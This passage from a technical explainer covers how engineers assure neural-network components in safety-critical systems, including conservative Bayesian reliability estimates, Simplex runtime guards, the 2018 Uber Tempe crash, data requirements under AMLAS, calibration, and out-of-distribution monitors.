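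The method is called conservative Bayesian inference. It is Bayesian because it updates an earlier probability with new evidence, and conservative because it assumes the worst about whatever the engineers don't know. Let *c* be their confidence that the system has no faults. If it does have faults, it fails with some unknown probability *p* per hour. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of *m* more is

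[*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The engineers use whichever value of *p* makes this chance lowest. A very high *p* is not the worst case, because such a system would already have failed in testing. The worst case is a fault just rare enough to have escaped so far. For large *n*, the results are:

| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Chance of no failure in the next *n* hours | Chance of no failure in the next 10*n* hours |
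|---|---|---|
| 95% | At least 99% | At least 96% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 10% | At least 48% | At least 16% |

With 95 percent prior confidence, *n* hours of testing therefore support a prediction for ten times as long. Most of the assurance in the first row comes from the prior rather than the tests, so the prediction is justified only if the 95 percent confidence is.

Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with staged deployment, which they call bootstrapping. A fleet may eventually have to operate for a billion hours, but in its first year it might run for only 100,000. To support that year, the engineers need 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, which ten test systems could complete in six weeks. If the first year passes without a failure, its 100,000 hours support the next million, and so on as the fleet grows. Each stage depends on future operation resembling past operation,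 so the engineers have to check whether software updates, security threats or changes in the environment have made the earlier hours unrepresentative.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the safety researcher Philip Koopman rejects bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience, but accepts it when engineers start with justified confidence. He also objects that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this, since the estimated failure probability is highest in the first year. They reply that the approach is still ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage and the estimate falls further as the fleet gains experience.

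Their reply works if the first-year risk is tolerable to the people who bear it. For driverless cars, those people include pedestrians, who never agreed to take part. The reply also depends on what happens after a failure, because the calculation covers only failure-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet much safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps running. It is less clear that this holds for repairs made by retraining.

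Engineers probably cannot have the required prior confidence in a neural network. For conventional software, that confidence comes from understanding why the design works, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for most learned components. Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour could replace some of that understanding, but Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the available techniques scale only to relatively simple systems.

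The calculation also requires a real chance that the system has no faults, and a network that makes errors on its own test images has faults. If every wrong output of the runway network counts as a fault, *c* is zero and the method guarantees nothing. Engineers could instead apply the method to a failure of the whole system, such as leaving the runway, because a controller that tolerates the network's errors might make that failure impossible. They would then need good reasons to believe that the controller can handle every error the network might make.

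A weaker prior is easier to justify. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, one of the researchers who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem argues that nobody would build a driverless car without abundant precautions, so the realistic question is how much evidence from driving adds to the safety claims a developer could already make. The researcher also complains that developers still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

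A developer might be 90 percent confident that a new release fails less often than some stated rate, because the previous release did. That confidence is reasonable only if the two releases behave alike. The developer can check this by running both on the same recorded drives and examining every difference in their outputs, but the comparison covers only the situations in the recordings.

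## Reducing risk by changing the system around the component

Engineers can't yet show that a neural network fails as rarely as the strictest integrity levels require. But they can often make the whole system safer by changing where it operates, what the network decides and what happens when the network is wrong.

### The order of preference

MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard, ranks mitigations in five steps, and engineers in other industries follow much the same order. Suppose a driverless shuttle bus might hit a pedestrian:

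| Order | Kind of measure | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the hazard | Run the bus on a fenced track that pedestrians cannot enter |
| 2 | Reduce the risk by design | Limit the bus to 10 miles an hour, so that it stops sooner and hits less hard |
| 3 | Add a safeguard | Fit a separate automatic emergency brake |
| 4 | Warn people | Sound an alarm when someone is close to the bus |
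| 5 | Rely on procedure | Train an attendant to watch the road and press a stop button |

Measures higher on the list need fewer things to go right on each trip. A fence works even if nobody is paying attention, while the attendant has to notice the danger, decide to act and press the button in time. Engineers move down the list when a better measure is impossible or too expensive, and they usually combine several measures.

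Hazards are easiest to remove before the design begins. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a shuttle on an isolated track would not need sophisticated AI perception. A company that has already promised a service on ordinary streets can no longer choose an isolated track.

### Simpler conditions and a smaller role for the AI

Yu and colleagues describe two ways to reduce risk through the design of the whole system. Engineers can simplify the operating conditions, which makes the AI less likely to fail, or give the AI less responsibility, which makes its failures less severe.

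A company might simplify the conditions by keeping its self-driving cars on motorways, where other drivers behave more predictably than on city streets, or by flying an aircraft only to airports where the company has collected training data. The illustrative pedestrian detector failed in about 34 of every million encounters, and dusk accounted for 5 percent of the encounters but 72 percent of the failures. If the car drives only in daylight, the rate falls to 10 per million.

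A car restricted to daylight can't take people home from work on dark winter evenings, and it needs somewhere safe to stop if a trip runs past dusk. The restriction is easy to enforce, though, because a light sensor can detect dusk without a neural network, whereas detecting fog may require one.

In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) give the AI a smaller role. Like the leak predictor in their earlier example, their system is meant to let people who refuel ships with hydrogen act before an emergency shutdown. Existing sensors show only the current concentration of leaked gas, and a detailed physical simulation takes hours. Within seconds, the AI estimates the size of the leak and forecasts its spread, with a margin of uncertainty, but it does not control any equipment. A separate emergency shutdown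 system, run by conventional logic, closes the valves when the gas reaches the concentration at which it can burn.

A wrong forecast therefore can't keep the valves open, but the station needs operators who can interpret a forecast and respond within minutes. The forecasts were accurate in tests, with an average concentration error of about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of 0.01. But the data came from an open-ended rectangular channel, and a ship's tank room may behave differently.

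Flehmig and colleagues put the forecaster at level D on ISO/IEC's scale, where separation prevents the AI from affecting the safety function. Level C seems more accurate because the forecaster is meant to reduce how often the shutdown has to act, and a falsely reassuring forecast could make the shutdown act more often by leading operators to wait.

Yu and colleagues concede that giving the AI a smaller role is often infeasible when the product is meant to act on its own. A driverless taxi, for example, cannot just advise a driver. Its designers can still restrict the AI to tasks that need it, such as recognising objects, and use conventional software to plan and control the car's movements. They can also add a guard.

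### How a guard works

A guard is a separate and usually simpler mechanism that checks a learned component's output and can override it. Runtime assurance is the use of guards while the system is operating. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001.

In a car, the primary controller consists of the neural network and the software that acts on its output. It drives the car during normal operation. A monitor repeatedly checks the car's speed and distance from obstacles. If these meet a switching condition, the monitor transfers control to a backup controller, which stops the car and is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

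*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The network can propose any action, but its commands take effect only while the monitor allows them. The backup can be less capable than the network because it only has to stop the car, not finish the journey.

The switching condition has to take effect while the backup can still succeed. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles an hour), the backup brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and half a second passes before the brakes respond. With *v* for speed, *t* for the delay and *a* for the deceleration, the stopping distance is

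*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 7.5 + 18.75 ≈ 26 metres

The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is about 26 metres away. If it waits until 20 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 8.7 metres per second. On a wet road where the car can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared, the guard has to act at 45 metres. The engineers can make the guard estimate the road's grip, which adds another possible source of failure, or make it always use the wet-road distance, which means braking too early on dry roads.

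The same formula gives a speed limit. If the guard's sensor can reliably detect obstacles only within 20 metres, the car must not exceed 12.8 metres per second, however well the neural network detects obstacles.

A guard could also provide the fallback that the runway-alignment design lacks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents one for a similar network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without a neural network, using satellite positioning, conventional image processing or motion sensors. The system uses the estimate with the highest confidence to command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover. When Cofer's team deliberately used a badly trained network, the guard intervened to keep the aircraft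 safe. An aircraft that has just landed is harder to protect, because it needs steering until it stops.

### The risk that a guard leaves

Suppose a network produces one dangerous output in 10,000 hours, and the system handles every dangerous output that the guard catches:

| Share of dangerous outputs the guard misses | Dangerous outputs that get through | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no guard) | 1 in 10,000 hours | None |
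| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 100 times |
| 30% | 1 in 33,000 hours | 3.3 times |

A guard might miss 1 percent of all pedestrians in tests but 30 percent of the pedestrians that the network also misses, because both can fail to detect someone in a dark coat at dusk. The residual risk depends on the second rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that this rate is no higher than 1 percent, the team would need about 300 dangerous outputs from the network, and the guard would have to catch them all. This network would take 3 million hours to produce that many, so the team would have to stage or simulate them.

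Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the two failure probabilities as if they were independent, as some engineers do, and conclude that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands together fail once in 100 million. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, and no feasible test could confirm independence to that level, although tests can support modest confidence in it. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, experience with digital controls in nuclear plants suggests that the main concern is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. For a camera network, the guard might use lidar, which supplies its own light and so depends much less on the time of day.

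A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If it makes one needless emergency stop every 100 hours, it makes 100 of them for each dangerous output from this network. If one needless stop in 100 leads to a rear-end collision, the guard causes about as many collisions as it prevents. It may still be worthwhile if it prevents deaths and causes only minor damage, but the hazard table should list needless stops with their own severity and probability. Making the guard less sensitive would reduce needless stops, but it would also miss more real dangers.

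### Results from aircraft, cars and robots

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on a modified F-16 fighter. It does not switch abruptly to the backup. It blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

The value of *λ* is near 0 when the aircraft is well within its limits and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe region. The guard finds that edge by repeatedly simulating its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the aircraft's current position. If the simulated turn stays within the limits, the aircraft is still in the safe region. Suppose the pilot rolls towards forbidden airspace at 40 degrees per second while the backup commands a roll of 20 degrees per second in the other direction. The aircraft still rolls towards the boundary at 10 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.5, but rolls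 away from it at 14 degrees per second when *λ* is 0.9.

In 14 tests during flights in September 2024, pilots deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft never crossed an altitude or airspace boundary, but it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the guard limited only the command and the aircraft's response overshot it. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and the guard began to intervene quite far from the altitude floor.

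These are good results for a full-size aircraft, but 14 successes alone would only put an upper bound of about 19 percent on the failure rate. The mathematical proof of safety adds to the evidence, although it assumes a simplified aircraft in still air. The tests also used a human pilot. Because the guard uses only the commands and the aircraft's state, much of the result should apply to an AI pilot, unless the AI gives rapid or erratic commands that no human pilot would.

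Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tried to make a car's guard less disruptive. In a driving simulator, they replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so that the car behaved as if its network had missed an obstacle. A conventional lidar algorithm acted as the guard. They ran each combination ten times:

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
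|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 | 10 |
| With the guard | 0 | 1 |
| With a guard that also uses lane positions | 0 | 7 |

The basic guard prevented every collision but usually stopped the car for obstacles that were not in its way. The improved version gets the lane positions from the neural network and only eases off the accelerator if the obstacle is in the next lane. In a separate experiment, the guard reported the obstacle to the planning software so that it could choose a new route, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

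Letting a guard use the output of the network it supervises is risky. Bansal and colleagues prove that their original guarantee still holds, but it covers only cases where nothing but obstacle detection fails. If the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the basic guard would still brake, while the improved one might not. The researchers accept a small loss of robustness in return for fewer needless stops. The loss could be larger than it looks, because both outputs come from the same sensor data and may fail together. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that every obstacle is either still or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

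Simplex guards can also be too restrictive. Engineers have to prove in advance which states the backup can recover from, and a cautious proof limits the primary controller to a small set of states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, give a mobile robot several backup controllers and calculate the safe region during operation. The robot stayed safe under injected faults, and the guard protected it from a controller trained by imitation learning.

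### Conventional safeguards or trust in the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on AI safety in safety-critical systems. Engineers who take the dependability perspective trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with components they can verify by conventional means, as engineers have long done with commercial software of unknown quality. Those who take the trustworthiness perspective train, test and restrict the AI itself until they can justify relying on it.

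Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective because they consider large networks too opaque to support strong claims. They add that work on trustworthy AI often fails to assess realistically what harm the AI could do. They accept that both approaches have merit and that most real systems will need some of each.

The dispute matters most when the guard has to perceive its surroundings. A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace is easy to guard because a conventional navigation system can locate the drone. A car's guard has to detect what is on the road. If it relies on the neural network's own detections to check the car's plans, and the network has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a plan that hits the pedestrian.

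One way to reduce risk is to add a simple guard that detects obstacles without machine learning and brakes. Engineers could verify it, but it covers only some of the hazards. A US study sorted crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. The American Automobile Association found that existing automatic brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against side-on collisions at junctions. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider the counterargument that a last-second guard doesn't need to know how the danger arose, because the car can only brake or swerve. This simplifies the choice of response, but the guard still has to detect the other car approaching from the side.

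A guard with its own neural network could recognise more dangers and respond earlier and more gently, but engineers would then have to justify trusting that network. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layering both kinds of guard, much as nuclear plants layer their systems. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system, the only one that needs the strongest assurance, stops it if the other two fail.

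In a car, the main network might classify an object as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The simple guard would detect an unidentified obstacle at the last moment and brake hard. A middle layer, using different AI perception, could change lanes earlier as a precaution. The simple guard would then rarely have to act, but it would still be there if the middle layer failed. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose several simple guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and cameras with speed control for motorways. Another component would then have to recognise the conditions and choose the right guard.

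The dependability perspective is clearly better for a drone in a fixed airspace. No simple guard yet covers enough of the hazards a car faces in a city, so part of the car's safety case has to depend on the AI, whichever perspective the engineers prefer. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is encouraging for the trustworthiness perspective, but that rate reflects the whole service, not just its neural networks.

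### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

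| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
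| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; the software recognises an emergency |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it repeatedly lost the history of her movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This hazard was foreseeable, since the central reservation had a brick pattern that looked like a path and four signs telling people not to cross.

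When the software detected the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent, needless manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the human operator was supposed to take over, but the operator got no alert. If the car could still avoid a collision after the delay within Uber's braking limits, it would brake as hard as those limits allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

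Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had responded instantly. With a 0.3-second delay, it would have hit her at about 20 miles an hour. This rough calculation suggests that immediate full braking would have made the collision much less severe.

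The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency brake could have served as a guard, but Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency brake avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling at just over 43 miles an hour, the top speed at which Volvo's system could protect pedestrians. Even so, the result is strong evidence that Uber had removed a useful safeguard without replacing it.

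That left the operator as the only protection in an emergency. She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

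Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to apply the maximum permitted braking even when that can only make a crash less severe. It also made Volvo's warning and emergency brake available while its own system was driving, so the incompatibility could evidently be overcome. Uber said the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). At that speed the car would have been about 80 metres away, with ample room to stop. But Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation.

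### How well people supervise

The Tempe operator's record shows why procedure comes last in the order of preference. Cameras recorded her for about 39 minutes on public roads. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards where she kept her phone. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. If the software had failed at a random moment, the chance that she was looking away would have been about one in three, similar to the miss rate of the guard that misses 30 percent of dangerous outputs.

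The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving, and had received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. A better record can therefore make a system harder to supervise.

Operators also need time to take over. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels 60 metres in that time. The warning was routine, so she may not have hurried, and one measurement is weak evidence about other drivers. But Uber's one-second delay allowed her only a third of that time, without a warning. Yu and colleagues point out that operators who act only in emergencies can perform badly because they go suddenly from having almost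 nothing to do to a high workload under stress.

A human supervisor can still be a useful safeguard. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the Uber crash or make it less severe. But the company has to design its operations to keep operators attentive, and check that they are. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had also reduced the crew from two operators to one, according to Fortune.

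After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. If two operators each looked away 34 percent of the time, independently, both would be looking away about 12 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher, because two colleagues in conversation are not independent. Real-time monitoring addresses inattention more directly because an alarm can sound while there is still time to look up, but it can't detect whether someone facing the road is thinking about it.

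## Reducing risk inside the component

Speed limits, guards and attentive operators reduce the harm a neural network's errors can do. A team can also work on the network and its data to try to make dangerous errors rarer, or at least to notice them. This work starts from the hazard table.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

A developer can't train a network on an entry such as "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". Shahbeigi and Hawkins, in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, caution that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit components that get their behaviour from data. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns such an entry into requirements that a developer can use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published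 the first version. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply its six stages to a car that has to obey stop signs:

| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | States what the component must do to keep the system safe, whatever technology it uses | Detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of images within 80 metres; report a non-existent one in under 1% of images; place signs within 1.2 metres |
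| Requirements | Translates this into measures of performance and robustness | A mean average precision of at least 0.90 in all listed conditions |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Images for every viable combination of the conditions |
| Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one | Choose the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| Verification | Tests the model on data its developers have not seen | Add hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
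| Deployment | Checks that the model still meets its requirements inside the system | Test the detector as part of the car |

The translation in the second stage can go wrong. Mean average precision combines the share of signs found, the share of reports that are correct and how well the reported outlines fit. A detector that finds 92 percent of the signs and never reports a false one scores about 0.92, which meets the requirement of 0.90 but misses the safety requirement to find 95 percent of signs. Developers therefore need to show, as Paterson and colleagues ask, that the chosen threshold satisfies the original requirements.

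The data requirement is also demanding. The listed conditions are four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. In the worked example, the team has too few images with heavy rain and fills the gap with synthetic ones.

AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and assumes that the earlier hazard analysis got them right. If that analysis missed a hazard, no stage of AMLAS will produce data for it.

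### A pedestrian detector at night

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK, their simulated emergency-braking system. SMIRK operates only in daylight, so the numbers in this night-time example are illustrative.

A driverless car travels at 14 metres per second (about 31 miles an hour). On a wet road it decelerates at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. Its headlights make a pedestrian visible from 60 metres. The car therefore travels 20 metres, which takes 1.4 seconds, before it must start to brake, and its camera takes 14 images in that time. The tracking software accepts an object as a pedestrian after five detections.

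| Link in the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| System hazard | The car is approaching a pedestrian in the dark and does not brake |
| System safety requirement | The car brakes in time in at least 999 of 1,000 night-time encounters |
| Component safety requirement | The network detects the pedestrian in at least 5 of the 14 images, in at least 1,999 of 2,000 encounters |
| Data requirement | At least 200 separate encounters for each of 54 combinations of clothing, street lighting, weather and walking direction |
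| Test | 6,000 new encounters, sampled as they occur in real use, without a failure; 300 more for each of the most dangerous combinations |

The component gets half of the permitted failures, and the tracking software, the brakes and everything else share the other half. Its requirement is expressed in encounters rather than images because misses cluster in consecutive images. The figure of 6,000 encounters comes from the 3/*n* rule for failure-free tests, and the 300 extra encounters support a limit of 1 percent for each dangerous combination.

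The team can use the chain in both directions. If the network fails in 6 of the 300 encounters with dark coats on unlit roads in the rain, the team knows which part of the dataset to extend. It may also find a mistake higher up the chain. Suppose heavy rain cuts the range of the headlights to 50 metres. The camera then takes only 7 useful images, and more training data might not be enough. If the car slows to 10 metres per second, it can stop in 22 metres, which leaves time for 28 images of the pedestrian.

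Developers have to break down test results by the same groups as the data. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK's detector missed 0.14 percent of all pedestrians in the internal test data, but 169 of 778, or 22 percent, of those at the edge of the image. These images are so few that they barely affect the average, but a pedestrian who steps out between parked vans enters the image from the side. SMIRK is required to perform adequately in every situation within its design domain, so this result needed a stronger response than a note that the detector did better on the other groups.

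### Weighting rare cases and dangerous errors

When the team can't collect enough rare cases, it can make each one count for more in training. With a weight *w* for each example and *ℓ* for its loss, the developers replace the plain average loss with

weighted loss = Σ*wℓ* / Σ*w*

Suppose 100 of 10,000 training images show people in dark coats. If every image has a weight of 1, these images make up 1 percent of the total weight. Raising their weight to 20 increases their share to 17 percent, so errors on them have a much larger effect on training.

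Weighting examples helps less than adding new images, such as those that removed most of the runway-alignment network's extra loss at night. With weighting alone, the network can't learn about coats that the 100 images don't show. A large network may also fit all its training examples almost perfectly, in which case each loss is close to zero and multiplying it by 20 changes little.

The team can also account for consequences when the system acts on the output. If *p* is the probability that an object is a pedestrian, *M* the cost of failing to brake for one and *F* the cost of braking for nothing, the car should brake when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

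*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a pedestrian is 50 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is ahead exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent.

Developers can easily apply the same preference twice. If they give pedestrians 50 times the weight in training, a perfectly trained network would report a probability of about 50 percent when the true probability is 2 percent. If the car also has a braking threshold of 2 percent, it would brake when the true probability of a pedestrian is only about 1 in 2,500. The team has to choose either the extra weight or the low threshold, or correct the network's probabilities before using them.

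### Calibrating confidence

The braking rule works only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 90 percent of the outputs to which it gives 90 percent confidence should be correct. Developers check this by sorting test outputs into bands of similar confidence and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of outputs in each band.

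Modern networks tend to be overconfident. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores *z* by a single number *T* before converting them into probabilities:

confidence in class *k* = exp(*zₖ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

If the scores for "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" are 4 and 0, the confidence is 98 percent when *T* is 1 and 88 percent when *T* is 2. Developers choose the *T* that fits best on examples they kept out of training. Changing *T* doesn't change which class scores highest, so the network makes as many mistakes as before. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, who popularised the method in 2017, reduced one image classifier's calibration error from about 17 percent to about 1 percent.

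This success was on new images from the same source as the old ones. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration got worse as test images differed more from the training data, even with temperature scaling. Flehmig and colleagues report well-calibrated uncertainty for their hydrogen forecasts, but the calibration would need to be checked again in a real tank room.

A detector can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident in some conditions. Suppose it reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with 90 percent confidence. Of the 950 reports made in daylight, 874 are correct, and of the 50 made at night, 26 are. Overall, 90 percent of the reports are correct, which matches the stated confidence, but at night only 52 percent are. The team should therefore check calibration separately for each scenario in its data requirements.

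Calibration doesn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no detection to attach a confidence to. To catch these failures, the team needs a monitor that evaluates the whole image.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One kind of monitor is designed to detect inputs that differ from the training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs. SMIRK does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, in this case by about 97 percent, and then reconstructs it. The network learns to reconstruct images well if they are like those in its training data. If the reconstruction differs too much from the original, SMIRK treats the image as unfamiliar and does not brake for the object in it. Other monitors check simple image properties such as brightness, or compare the detector's internal signals with those it produced for training images.

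*Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines the usual measure. Testers set the monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95 percent of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The monitor rejects the other 5 percent of familiar inputs, which researchers often treat as a minor drawback. With a camera that takes ten images a second, this causes a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the system has to combine several images before it reacts.

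Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft was in the permitted approach zone, using its position and attitude. Another checked brightness, saturation and two other properties of the image. The last compared the network's internal signals with those from its correct detections in training. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of the 2,212 test images. The percentages below follow from the published results:

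| Monitor | Errors caught | Good images rejected | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Appearance of the image | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Internal signals | 20% | 8% | 11% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 41% |

Catching half of the errors is only a modest improvement on chance, because a monitor that rejected 41 percent of the images at random would catch 41 percent of the errors. Only the monitor of internal signals did much better than chance. Among the images that all three monitors accepted, the error rate was still about 18 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

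The test was strict in some ways. The network had to outline the runway quite accurately, and the position monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach zone even if the network handles them well. In simulated heavy fog, the appearance monitor did what its designers wanted, rejecting 95 percent of the images and catching 96 percent of the errors. Rejecting that many images amounts to switching the network off, which may be the right response if the aircraft has another way to land. But with medium simulated frosting, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 39 percent, and the same monitor caught only 16 percent of the errors.

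Unfamiliarity is a poor guide to error because networks handle many unfamiliar images well and fail on some familiar ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor on the detector's own misses. It compares the detector's internal signals with a description of the image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and raises an alarm when the two don't fit together. They set each monitor to a 5 percent false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs, and measured how many of the people in the accepted images the detector found:

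| Monitor | Ordinary photographs | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Three standard out-of-distribution methods | 65.1–65.5% | 67.3–68.3% |
| Monitor trained on the detector's misses | 84.5% | 71.4% |

On ordinary photographs, the trained monitor is clearly better than the standard methods, which hardly changed the result. It loses much of this advantage in bad weather, when a car would need it most. The conclusion reports about 85 percent for unfamiliar kinds of image too, but the paper's results average 34.2 percent across six such kinds, including cartoons and tattoos, compared with 29.1 percent without a monitor.

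Some of the gain may also come from rejecting crowded scenes. The monitor learned to reject any image in which the detector misses at least one person, and a miss is more likely when there are many people. A car on a crowded street must still act when the monitor rejects an image, so its designers would have to decide what it does then. The method also runs a second large network on every image, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not yet measured the delay this adds.

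### Why test results for these monitors don't transfer

SMIRK's filter shows how much a monitor's performance can depend on the test data. Borg and colleagues tried it on two datasets from the same simulator, with the same road and weather but different pedestrians and objects. These are the results within 80 metres:

| Dataset | False detections without and with the filter | Missed pedestrians without and with the filter |
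|---|---|---|
| Internal test data | 444 → 13 | 173 → 193 |
| Independent verification data | 330 → 23 | 210 → 2,972 |

The filter removed most false detections on both datasets. It also rejected 20 correct detections (0.02 percent) on the internal test data and 2,762 (1.8 percent) on the verification data. A team with only the internal test data would have had no reason to expect the higher rate.

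The extra misses also make SMIRK fail a requirement as originally written, which allows two or more misses in at most 1 percent of runs of five images. On the verification data, the filter raised this figure from 0.13 percent to 2.3 percent. Borg and colleagues count the requirement as met because their results table uses a limit of 3 percent. The consequences could be worse than the percentage suggests, because SMIRK never reconsiders an object once the filter has rejected it, so wrongly rejecting a person at 60 metres prevents the car from braking for them later.

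Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found a similar problem in how developers set up these monitors. Developers usually tune a monitor on a collection of images chosen to represent unfamiliar inputs. When Mondal and colleagues changed the collection, the monitors' error rates varied enough to change their ranking. A team could therefore pick the monitor that performed best in a benchmark when another would have performed better in service.

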